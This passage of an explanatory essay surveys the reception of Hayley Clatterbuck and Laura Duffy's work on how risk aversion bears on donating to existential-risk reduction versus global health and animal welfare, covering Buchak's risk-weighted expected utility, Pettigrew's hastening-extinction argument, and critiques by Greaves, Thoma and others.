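# How Hayley Clatterbuck's work on risk aversion and existential risk has been received

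## What Clatterbuck and her colleagues claimed

Hayley Clatterbuck is a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and a researcher at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how limited money can do the most good. In 2023 and 2024 she and her colleagues there, above all Laura Duffy, asked how a donor's attitude to risk should affect the choice between charitable causes. One such cause was reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Clatterbuck argues that the answer depends on what the donor most wants to avoid. Donors who want to avoid the worst states of the world have more reason than usual to work against extinction, while those who want to avoid wasting their money or doing harm with it have less and may prefer to fund bednets.

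Both donors depart from expected value maximization, which means choosing the option with the highest average value when its possible outcomes are weighted by their probabilities. Many people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, reason this way, which gives them a strong reason to fund work on existential risk. If humanity survives, the future may hold vastly more people than the present, so even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction can have a higher expected value than a near-certain benefit to a few people today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that, on conservative assumptions, cutting the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Much of the practical case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a top moral priority, rests on calculations like this.

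Clatterbuck's team examined the argument in the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a series of posts from 2023. Rethink Priorities introduced the series as a test of the beliefs that donors should maximize expected value and that doing so puts existential-risk work ahead of everything else. The team did not defend any particular split of money between causes. In 2024 it followed with the CRAFT sequence, which presented tools for dividing a budget, including a portfolio builder with several decision theories.

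Part of the CURVE work questioned the second belief without relying on risk aversion. Clatterbuck (2024) went through the results in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk at an EA Global conference. Duffy had counted only the next 120 to 180 years and found that projects that cut existential risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars did roughly as well as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Their colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán had found that the value of the future could vary by a factor of 110 million depending on the assumptions about growth and later risk. These results are a problem for people who maximize expected value, while risk aversion raises doubts about whether to maximize it at all.

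### Three attitudes to risk

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which Duffy wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2023, opens with a donor choosing between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but a donor who takes it will almost certainly save nobody. Someone who refuses it for that reason shows difference-making risk aversion, which means she gives extra weight to the possibility that her action will make no difference or leave things worse than if she had done nothing.

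Suppose now that the gamble would save only 900 people. Its expected value drops to nine lives, below that of the safe option, but a donor might still take it because 900 deaths would be so terrible. This is avoid-the-worst risk aversion, which gives extra weight to the worst possible states of the whole world. Most standard models of risk aversion describe this attitude. Clatterbuck told her audience to measure how strongly they held it by how early they had got to the airport.

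Duffy's last variation offers an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths, but both estimates are very uncertain. They give an expected gain of 18 lives, more than any other option. A donor may still decline it out of ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on probabilities that are themselves uncertain.

A person can hold more than one of these attitudes, and Clatterbuck thinks ambiguity aversion often combines well with either of the others. Avoid-the-worst and difference-making risk aversion often lead to different choices, including about existential risk. Avoid-the-worst risk aversion favors donating to prevent extinction, because extinction is among the worst things that could happen to the world, while difference-making risk aversion counts against it, because a given donation will most probably change nothing.

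### From Buchak's formula to the difference one makes

To put numbers on these attitudes, Clatterbuck and Duffy started from risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the theory of the Princeton philosopher Lara Buchak. Rank the outcomes of an act from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u. Expected utility is then a kind of staircase. The agent is sure of at least u(x₁), and each further step up counts in proportion to the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak keeps the steps and changes the weights:

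REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk function r turns a probability into a decision weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², Buchak's working example, a probability of one half of getting a better outcome receives a weight of only one quarter. Clatterbuck illustrated this with a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The expected gain is $50. With r(p) = p², the agent starts from a sure loss of $100 and adds a quarter of the $300 difference between the outcomes. She therefore values the bet at −$25 and declines it.

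Buchak had applied her ideas to charity some months before the CURVE posts and independently of them. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), she argued that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each give a donor good reason to split her money between organisations.

Clatterbuck and Duffy's adaptation changes what goes into the formula. In each possible state of the world they subtract the background value, meaning the value the world would contain whatever the agent does. What remains is the difference d that the act makes in that state. They rank the states by d and apply Buchak's weights to the new list:

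Difference-making REU = d₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(d₂ − d₁) + … + r(pₙ)(dₙ − dₙ₋₁)

The edit changes which futures rank worst. Buchak's ranking puts a future in which humanity dies out despite the donation at the bottom. The adapted ranking scores that future at zero, the same as every other future in which the donation changed nothing, and puts futures in which the donation did harm at the bottom.

Clatterbuck first tried the method on animals, with invented figures that show how much the two rankings can differ. A donor can raise the lives of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 units of value each to zero, or raise the lives of 1,000 people from 10 units each to 50. The shrimp have a 0.1 chance of being sentient. In expected value, helping the shrimp gains 100,000 units over doing nothing, and helping the people gains 40,000. If the donor applies r(p) = p² to the value of the whole world, the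 gain from helping the shrimp rises to 190,000, and the gain from helping the people stays at 40,000. If she applies the same r to the difference she makes, the gain from helping the shrimp falls to 10,000, while the gain from helping the people is still 40,000 because it is certain. With the same beliefs and the same r, she would therefore help the shrimp under the first calculation and the people under the second.

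### Malaria against catastrophe

In 2024 Clatterbuck described a parallel case for existential risk. One donation has a 0.00000001 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Another, to the Against Malaria Foundation, has a 0.5 chance of success but would help far fewer people. She did not specify the size of the catastrophe, and concluded that a difference-making risk-averse donor will choose the second. The formula shows how large the catastrophe would have to be for that donor to choose the first.

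If the malaria benefit counts as 1, the donation's expected value is 0.5, so an expected-value maximizer switches to the long shot once averting the catastrophe is worth more than 50 million. With r(p) = p², the malaria donation scores 0.25 and the long shot scores its payoff times 10⁻¹⁶, so the payoff must exceed 2.5 quadrillion for the long shot to score higher.

If each life counts as one unit, saving the roughly eight billion people now on Earth would easily exceed the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives for the same tiny reduction in risk implies a payoff of ten quadrillion, which exceeds both. So although the higher threshold is 50 million times the lower one, a donor who accepts Bostrom's figure could be quite averse to futility and still choose the long shot. The margin is thin, though, because the donor would choose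 malaria again if a successful malaria donation saved more than four lives. Clatterbuck allowed for this kind of sensitivity. Her fallback claim is that difference-making risk aversion moves a donor towards malaria relative to expected value maximization, whichever option ranks higher in the end.

Avoid-the-worst risk aversion reduces the payoff that the long shot needs to be the better choice. Suppose humanity has a 0.9 chance of escaping catastrophe and the long-shot donation adds 0.00000001 to it. With r(p) = p², the weight on escaping rises by 1.8 times that amount. Even if the malaria donation keeps its full 0.5, the long shot is now better once its payoff exceeds about 28 million. This calculation assumes that the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, which Clatterbuck later questioned.

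### Duffy's model

Duffy replaced the invented figures with estimates, many of which she described as guesses. In global health she modelled the Against Malaria Foundation and a campaign for road-safety laws. For animals she modelled campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in the water of shrimp farms. She also sketched two existential-risk projects, one "risky" and one "conservative". The risky one has a larger expected effect than the conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect and less certain to push the risk in the right direction. She gave each project a near-term version, with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years, and a long-term version, with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

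Her revised scores from November 2023 are powers of ten. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of risk-weighted value per $1,000, and a score of −3 means the project is worse than doing nothing by the same amount. Units differ between columns, so the ranking within each column matters most.

| | Expected value | Whole-world REU | Whole-world REU, higher ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, lower ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, higher ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU | Difference-making WLU |
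|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | 3.7 | −5.1 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Long-term conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Near-term risky existential-risk project | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | 1.7 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Near-term conservative existential-risk project | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
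| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Chicken campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Weighted-linear utility (WLU), a rival theory that weights outcomes by how bad they are instead of by their rank, makes little difference here. Under either theory of difference-making, the long-term risky project falls from first place (5.0) to last (−5.3 or −5.4), while the chicken campaigns fall only from 3.1 to 2.8 or 2.6 and move into first place. But in the other four risk-averse columns, a long-term existential-risk project, usually the conservative one, still ranks first.

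Much of that contrast depends on what counts as making a difference. In the two columns where every existential-risk project scores below zero, Duffy credits a project only if it prevents a catastrophe. In the "expected difference" columns, she credits it for lowering the probability of one, and the long-term conservative project's score rises from −3.8 to 4.6. A donor who dislikes futility therefore has to decide whether reducing the risk of a catastrophe is futile if the catastrophe would not have happened anyway.

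Scores go negative only because a project might backfire. In the difference-making formula, every term after d₁ is zero or positive, so a donation that at worst does nothing cannot score below zero, however risk-averse the donor is. A small chance of harm can make a project's score negative because the formula gives it far more weight than an equally small chance of good. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe gets the weight of one in a trillion, while a one-in-a-million chance of causing one gets the weight of two in a million. In Duffy's separate model of the next few generations, projects with a 45% chance of raising the risk, if they affected it at all, scored below zero under even slight difference-making risk aversion. Some of these projects had a 90% chance of having an effect, so futility was not the main reason for their low scores. Projects for which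 the chance of raising the risk was only 10% did not fall below zero under slight to moderate aversion.

Duffy's "moderate" setting for difference-making REU, 0.05, describes someone who would give up a certain rescue of ten people for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance exceeded 5%. An expected-value maximizer would need only a chance above 1%. In a reply to a reader, Duffy said that she chose the figure using intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted better odds than 5%. This is weak evidence of how people weigh risk and doesn't show how they should weigh it. The setting is less risk-averse than r(p) = p², under which the chance would have to exceed 10%. If r is a simple power of p, Duffy's moderate donor would want a payoff of about 680 billion in Clatterbuck's malaria case, compared with 2.5 quadrillion under r(p) = p². According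 to the Rethink Priorities report, even a donor who required only a 3% chance would refuse every existential-risk project in the model.

The columns for whole-world REU give less support to Clatterbuck's claim that avoid-the-worst risk aversion strengthens the case for existential-risk work. Without ambiguity aversion, the long-term risky project still ranks first, but its lead over the malaria charity narrows from 3.7 powers of ten under expected value to 3.0. Some of the change may have nothing to do with risk, since Duffy built the REU column with a separate model that defines the period of impact differently. That model also counts the suffering of hens and shrimp as a bad state, along with the loss of the future, and a donor who wants to avoid that suffering has reason to spend on animals.

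The success of the chicken campaigns also depends on assumptions. Duffy assumed that hens have about a 90% chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a capacity for welfare averaging 0.29 of a human's. She estimated that if that capacity were between 0.01 and 0.04, the campaigns would probably still beat the malaria charity, but by less than a factor of ten. She left out diminishing returns, indirect effects and the option of spreading money across causes, and she presented the scores as dependent on her inputs and open to revision.

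Risk aversion produces differences between projects within a cause as sharp as those between causes, a finding that depends less on the exact inputs. The road-safety campaign, with about a 24% chance of success, has roughly the same expected value as the malaria charity but loses at least half its relative value under low to moderate difference-making risk aversion. When Rethink Priorities later announced a fund that gives across causes, it similarly noted that interventions in the same area differ widely in their chances of having no effect or doing harm.

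### Clatterbuck's own reading

In her 2024 talk, Clatterbuck told an audience that works on global catastrophes that donors who want to avoid the worst outcomes will probably lean further towards existential-risk work than they would if they considered only expected value. Donors who want to make a difference, or who dislike ambiguous odds, will lean towards global health. She presented these as consequences of attitudes that a reasonable person might hold, and she did not conclude that existential-risk work should lose its priority. But she said the team's research undermines the idea that only such work is worth funding, even for someone committed to maximizing expected value. She was most surprised by how well animal welfare did under every approach.

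Asked whether the project had changed her mind, she described herself as fairly averse to worst cases. She had also briefly found difference-making risk aversion plausible, but was now less inclined towards it. Her fullest defence of that attitude, also from 2024, is tentative. She had become more worried about ambiguity. The great value of existential-risk work often depends on a very small probability, and she saw no good way to tell whether that probability was one in a hundred thousand, one in a million or one in a billion.

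She also asked which projects might satisfy all three attitudes, and warned that her answers were speculative. In biosecurity, she favoured protective equipment and air filtration, which were very unlikely to make a pandemic more likely and would do some good even if no extinction-level pandemic occurred. She ranked technology for producing mRNA vaccines quickly in the middle, because it might also make viruses easier to engineer. She ranked searching for dangerous viruses or building them in laboratories last, because the potential benefit is huge but people could also do huge damage by misusing the information. In artificial intelligence, she considered governance and evaluations safer than work on new agentic capabilities, which she placed among the dangerous projects.

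Clatterbuck qualified her claim that fear of the worst favours existential-risk work with two warnings. First, a donor with that fear must watch for backfire even more closely than one who maximizes expected value, since a project that backfires could make the worst case more likely. Second, extinction may not be the worst case. Humanity could survive for a very long time with more factory farming than today, with huge numbers of digital minds suffering, or under a dictatorship that makes people miserable. Clatterbuck suggested that someone who fears those futures most should perhaps worry less about whether humanity survives than about how good or bad its future would be.

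## What Buchak's theory implies about human survival

If some futures would be worse than extinction, a donor who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes might have a reason not to prevent extinction. Richard Pettigrew (2022) went further in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, using Buchak's theory to argue that moderately risk-averse longtermists should prefer to hasten extinction. He wrote more than a year before the CURVE posts, so he was not answering Clatterbuck. When a reader pointed Duffy to a version of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, she replied that she had not seen it.

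Duffy and Pettigrew use the same formula but apply it to different outcomes. Duffy's model has eight possible states of the world, which differ in whether hens suffer, whether shrimp suffer and whether the future's value is lost. None of them includes a long future that is worse than no future, so preventing a catastrophe always moves probability from a worse state to a better one. Pettigrew adds a future in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. That future becomes the worst case, and preventing extinction makes it slightly more likely.

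Suppose, for illustration, that survival leads to a future worth +100 with probability 0.6 and to one worth −100 with probability 0.4. Survival then has an expected value of +20, while extinction is worth 0. An agent with r(p) = p² starts from −100 and adds 0.36 of the 200-point difference, which gives −28, so she prefers extinction. If the bad future were worth 0 instead of −100, survival would score +36 and she would prefer to survive.

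Real donors never choose between certain survival and certain extinction, and an agent who prefers certain extinction to survival can still prefer a small reduction in its probability. If this invented world already has a 10% chance of extinction, cutting it to 9% raises the agent's REU from −29.9 to −29.7, even though certain extinction would have a higher REU than either. She gains from a small increase in the chance of extinction only when that chance is already above about 23%. This is because extinction is a middle outcome here, so making it more likely lowers the probability of the good future as well as the bad one.

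### Insurance and lottery tickets

In her paper on charitable giving, Buchak compared three programmes with the same expected value, and the differences between them help to explain the disagreement. The first is almost certain to do a small amount of good. The second is "existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, which makes a terrible event less likely. The third is an "existential lottery ticket", such as a plan to colonise Mars, which makes a wonderful event more likely.

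Suppose, for illustration, that the terrible event is worth −100, the wonderful one +100 and everything else 0, and that each extreme has a 5% probability. Each programme adds one unit of expected value. With r(p) = p², the insurance adds 1.91 units of REU, the steady programme 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.11. Ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme, because nobody knows exactly how much a donation changes the odds of a rare event. A donor averse to both risk and ambiguity could choose either the insurance or the steady programme, depending on which aversion is stronger.

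Buchak compared three programmes that are equally good on average and concluded that risk aversion about the whole world never makes the steady one the best. Her result supports Clatterbuck's claim about avoid-the-worst risk aversion, provided the terrible event is extinction. In Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction is more like buying a lottery ticket that carries a small chance of disaster.

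### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew imagined a donor who can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, painlessly. When a charity changes the probability of extinction, the probabilities of the other futures shift in the opposite direction, in proportion to how likely each already was. He measured value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

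| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight if r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life. In expected value, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion such years. But when the exponent in the risk function is 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first and the Happy Future Fund last. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, yet it gets only about a fifth as much weight.

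Someone with an exponent of 1.5 would accept about 35 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is not extreme. Andreas Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak has suggested a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

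Pettigrew found that his ranking of the two charities held whatever the initial probability of extinction. The ranking is less secure if the happy future contains goods, such as art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, tripling the value of the happy future puts the Happy Future Fund ahead, but with an exponent of 1.6, even multiplying that value by eight does not.

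The case for hastening extinction depends heavily on the tiny probability that Pettigrew stipulated for the miserable future. A commenter on the forum doubted that such a future was even as likely as one in ten million, and asked what would happen if the figure were a thousand or a million times lower. Pettigrew answered that the result was reasonably sensitive to this, but that greater risk aversion could make up for a lower probability. With his own numbers, it can do little to make up for it. If the probability is one in a billion, the Happy Future Fund is still the best option for every risk-aversion exponent from 1 to 200, because replacing extinction with a middling future does more good than the added risk of misery does harm.

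He did not endorse the conclusion. He said he did not know what to make of it, and that he did not want to redirect anyone's giving or lead people to reject effective altruism.

### Choosing for people with other attitudes

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew also argued that everyone should choose as if they were risk-averse, because the decision affects other people. He built on Buchak's principle that when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, one should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thought this too strict and proposed giving extra weight to the more risk-averse people affected.

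Pettigrew's example is a group of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, and the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Since many people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he infers that even a donor who likes risk may have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, raised three objections to Pettigrew's argument, the first two of which concern this step. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon does not know the patient's general attitude to risk.

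They and Mogensen, who was answering both Buchak and Pettigrew, also use versions of the same puzzle. Suppose two people each prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Each also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people have these preferences, and Buchak's theory allows them. A policy-maker could give one person the sure million and the other the 10% chance of $5 million, as each prefers. Or she could give the first person the gamble and the second the 11% chance. If one draw from a hundred tickets decides both outcomes, she can arrange the prizes so that, whichever ticket is drawn, the two policies pay the same sums and differ at most in who receives them.

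Both people prefer the first policy, but someone who cares impartially about outcomes has no reason to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this as evidence that a person's attitude to risk does not show what is good for her, which removes one reason to defer to it. Mogensen instead concludes that respecting people's attitudes requires evaluating each person's prospects using her own attitude and only then combining the results. Pettigrew first adds up everyone's welfare in each future, then applies a single risk function to the totals. Mogensen's order fails for decisions about extinction, because someone who would exist in only some of the possible futures has no overall prospect to evaluate.

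Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's second objection is that present choices also affect future people's attitudes to risk. They imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties, with even odds of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in her settled thirties, who is sure to have a merely satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

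In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued that making a risky choice for someone else is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

The objections weaken Pettigrew's claim that everyone must be risk-averse about humanity's future, but they do not affect his argument about donors who are themselves risk-averse.

### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

The third objection does affect it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given cut in the probability of misery is better if it makes a good or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction quietly. Since people will go on wanting children, the realistic means would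 be war, engineered disease, runaway climate change or dangerous AI, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world.

This is a strong practical reply, but it does not restore the case for preventing extinction by any available means. A donor who accepts Pettigrew's numbers still has reason to prefer projects that improve the future to projects that only prolong it, much as Clatterbuck suggested.

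Other critics blame the theory itself. When Pettigrew posted his argument on the forum, one commenter took it as a powerful reason to reject Buchak's version of risk aversion. The commenter argued that the theory appeals mainly because it fits ordinary judgements about risk, yet ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one was far more likely. Pettigrew replied that expected utility also has implications most people would reject, such as giving up a million lives today for a 1-in-10¹⁴ increase in the chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The commenter answered that expected utility has other arguments in its favour, so a clash with intuition counts less against it. Pettigrew told another reader that Buchak's theory also has an argument for it beyond its fit with ordinary judgements.

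Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found a stranger implication. Suppose the civilisations on two planets will both become utopias, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², humanity would rather end itself than take this gamble. It can do so now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of working and would let it end the other civilisation too. Ending itself now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so the theory favours ending itself now, even though humanity would lose nothing by waiting and might be able to remove a gamble it considers unacceptable. This happens because the possibility of two empty planets adds a middle outcome, which takes more weight from the best case than from the worst. They left open whether this is reason enough to abandon the theory.

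### Does risk aversion disappear in the long run?

Buchak argues for splitting donations because it spreads risk. Suppose each $100 given to either of two charities does one or two units of good, with even odds. With the risk function r(p) = p², giving $200 to one charity scores 2.5. Splitting it scores 2.625 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if exactly one of them is certain to do two units of good per $100. The expected value is 3 in every case. The advantage of splitting can disappear if one charity already protects against a risk in the world, or if other donors have given heavily to one of them.

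Spreading bets over a lifetime reduces risk in the same way, and Johanna Thoma used this fact against Buchak in *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019). Her example is the coin toss that Clatterbuck later used, with a gain of $200 or a loss of $100. With r(p) = p², an agent declines a single toss. Two together still score −$12.50, but three score about $9 and a hundred score about $4,150, not far below their expected value of $5,000. An agent who expects many such bets should therefore plan to accept them all. If she should also stick to the best overall plan, a rule known as resolute choice, she must accept the first one too. Thoma concluded that Buchak's theory then gives nearly the same advice as expected utility. If agents may instead consider each bet alone, she argued, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

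In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson formally proved part of this argument and set out its limits. If the risk function is continuous, Buchak's theory will favour the option with the higher expected value once the choice is repeated independently enough times. A long enough series of other risky choices has the same effect. But the number of choices needed may be far more than anyone will face. One of his examples compares a donation that is certain to cure one person of blindness with another that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The second has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1.

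With r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble equals the average of the smaller of two independent draws from it. Making 10,000 of the long-shot donations has an REU of about 9,530 cures, compared with 10,000 for the same number of safe ones. The long shots have the higher REU only after roughly 320,000 repetitions, which would take a donor who gave once a week more than 6,000 years.

Wilkinson listed other exceptions. A risk-averse agent still prefers the safer of two options with equal expected value, however often she repeats the choice. Without resolute choice, she may also become more cautious near the end of her life, when few later gambles remain to balance the present one. Some decisions also have stakes so high that later choices cannot offset them, however many she expects to make. Wilkinson's examples include starting a war and directing foreign aid. He argued that a theory that differs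 from expected value theory only in such cases is still a real alternative, because those cases matter most.

Human extinction would be an extreme case of this kind. The long-run argument also requires the gambles to be largely independent, so that losses on some offset gains on others. A thousand donations to prevent extinction do not average out this way, because their results all depend on whether one species survives.

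## Is it rational to be risk averse about one's own difference?

In Clatterbuck's examples, donors prefer malaria work because they fear that their own money will do nothing or do harm. Four Oxford philosophers, including Greaves, MacAskill and Mogensen, criticised that attitude in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), about a year before the CURVE posts. They argued that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean preferring one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. They were not responding to Clatterbuck, but she wrote her 2024 defence of the attitude largely in reply to them. The peer-reviewed version of their paper (Greaves et al., 2024) appeared in *Philosophical Studies* about a month before her reply.

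Clatterbuck adapted her malaria example from the case of Evie in *On the desire to make a difference*. Evie has $1,000 to give, with perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of deciding whether humanity survives. People who choose global health in her position often say they are risk averse, but this explains their choice only if they mean risk in the difference they themselves make. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Greaves granted that thinking about one's own difference usefully directs attention to what one can control, but she argued that it is a mistake to assume it always leads to the same choices as thinking about what would be better.

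### Turning down the better bet

The paper's main example is a pair of bets on a fair coin. If the agent does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Bet A adds 10 either way. Bet B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is positive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Background value | 10 | 0 |
| World with bet A | 20 | 10 |
| World with bet B | 10 | 20 + x |
| Difference A makes | 10 | 10 |
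| Difference B makes | 0 | 20 + x |

If x were zero, each bet would give the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20. The bets would differ only in which side of the coin brought which result, and someone who cares about the world has no reason to mind that. Any positive x makes B better than A. B then stochastically dominates A, meaning that B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

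An agent who applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes nevertheless scores A at 10 and B at 5 + x/4, so she takes A whenever x is below 20. At x = 19, she chooses a world worth 15 on average over one worth 24.5. Duffy's moderate donor would also take A for x up to about 9, if r is a simple power of p. If the agent instead applies p² to the value of the whole world, A scores 12.5 and B scores 12.5 + x/4, so she takes B for any positive x. The problem therefore comes from subtracting the background value, not from caution about the world as a whole.

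Greaves and her co-authors concluded only that the preference cannot come from pure benevolence, not that it is always wrong. Clatterbuck noted that some philosophers think every rational choice must respect stochastic dominance. Anyone who agrees with them will consider this kind of risk aversion irrational. A defender can reply that it matters which side of the coin brings which result, because that determines what her own act achieves, but she can then no longer say that she cares only about how the world turns out.

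### Cautious donors acting together

The paper also describes two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky project saves either four lives or none, with even odds, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. With r(p) = p², the risky project scores 1 and the safe one 2 − x, so each donor chooses the safe project as long as x is below 1. If x is 0.9, their two safe projects together achieve the equivalent of 2.2 lives saved, whereas two risky projects would have saved four lives for certain.

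Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. They admit that purely benevolent people can also end up with a needlessly bad result, for instance because they misjudge what others will do. They also construct a case in which two people who care only about how the world turns out are certain to do worse because one is more risk-averse than the other. They reply that Rio and Renzo agree about everything and fail only because each gives too much weight to his own part. They do not consider this argument conclusive, and the coin example is harder to resist because it involves only one agent.

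Aversion to ambiguity in one's own difference does somewhat better than risk aversion because it need not lead to stochastically dominated choices, but it can still lead to collective defeat. Suppose two donors bet on a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red. A win on an urn with fifty balls of each colour saves ten lives, and a win on an urn with an unknown mix does slightly more good. Donors who dislike ambiguity may both choose the urn with known odds, even though one of them would be certain to win the larger prize if both chose the other urn.

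Charlotte, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who had seen an early presentation of the paper, used a similar case to ask whose risk should count. Her example has four equally likely states of the world. One option saves one life in every state, and each of four others saves five lives in a different state and nobody in the rest. If four friends each donate and are sufficiently cautious, they will all take the sure option and save four lives, although they could have saved five for certain by each choosing a different risky option. They can avoid this by being cautious as a group, but it is hard to say why the group should include these four friends and not strangers. Similarly, an adviser's successes and failures average out across many clients, so advice that suits a cautious adviser may be too risky for each client.

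Charlotte thought that only psychological reasons could justify being risk averse about one's own difference. Someone who would stop giving after five years without visible results may do more good in the long run by choosing projects that produce them.

### Caution as a practical rule

Clatterbuck offered two defences and presented neither as conclusive. Her practical defence is that donors can estimate roughly how much good bednets will do, but have no idea how much value the whole world will contain afterwards. A donor who wants the best possible world might therefore follow a simple rule of doing things that will probably help and avoiding things that might make matters worse. Clatterbuck compared this to a utilitarian argument that people should look after their own families first because they know most about the needs of those close to them.

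The rule works only if the donor can avoid dominated choices. In the coin example, B dominates A because the background is worse exactly when B pays off. Clatterbuck calculated that for this to happen, the background value on heads must exceed the value on tails by at least 10 and at most 10 + x. She added that when the background does not vary with the payoffs, an option cannot be dominated by a rival with a worse worst result.

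Clatterbuck thought that donating to fight malaria rather than to reduce existential risk is probably not a dominated choice, and a simple model supports her view. Suppose the future will be worth either nothing or some fixed, enormous amount. The existential-risk donation makes the enormous amount slightly more likely. But only the malaria donation can produce a world worth that amount plus the lives it saves, so the existential-risk donation cannot dominate it. This reasoning depends on the amount being fixed. She acknowledged the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that when background value is uncertain enough, the option with the higher expected value will almost always dominate.

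She also pointed out that ignoring the background is a strange way to be cautious. A person who owes a bookmaker $1,000 by tomorrow should play safe if he already has $950, but should probably try a long shot if he has only $100. A donor who ignores the background cannot tell which of these positions the world is in. Clatterbuck saw that this could become an argument against all risk aversion. Donors who include the background should act as expected-value maximizers, because it is so large compared with anything they do, while donors who exclude it may make dominated choices. The argument is less convincing for existential risk, because preventing extinction changes the background. Pettigrew's cautious donors include all of it and still reach very different conclusions from expected-value maximizers.

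Clatterbuck said that difference-making risk aversion is "not always, maybe not very often" an effective strategy for doing the most good overall. She concluded that a persuasive case for it would have to show that making a difference is valuable in itself.

### Is making a difference good in itself?

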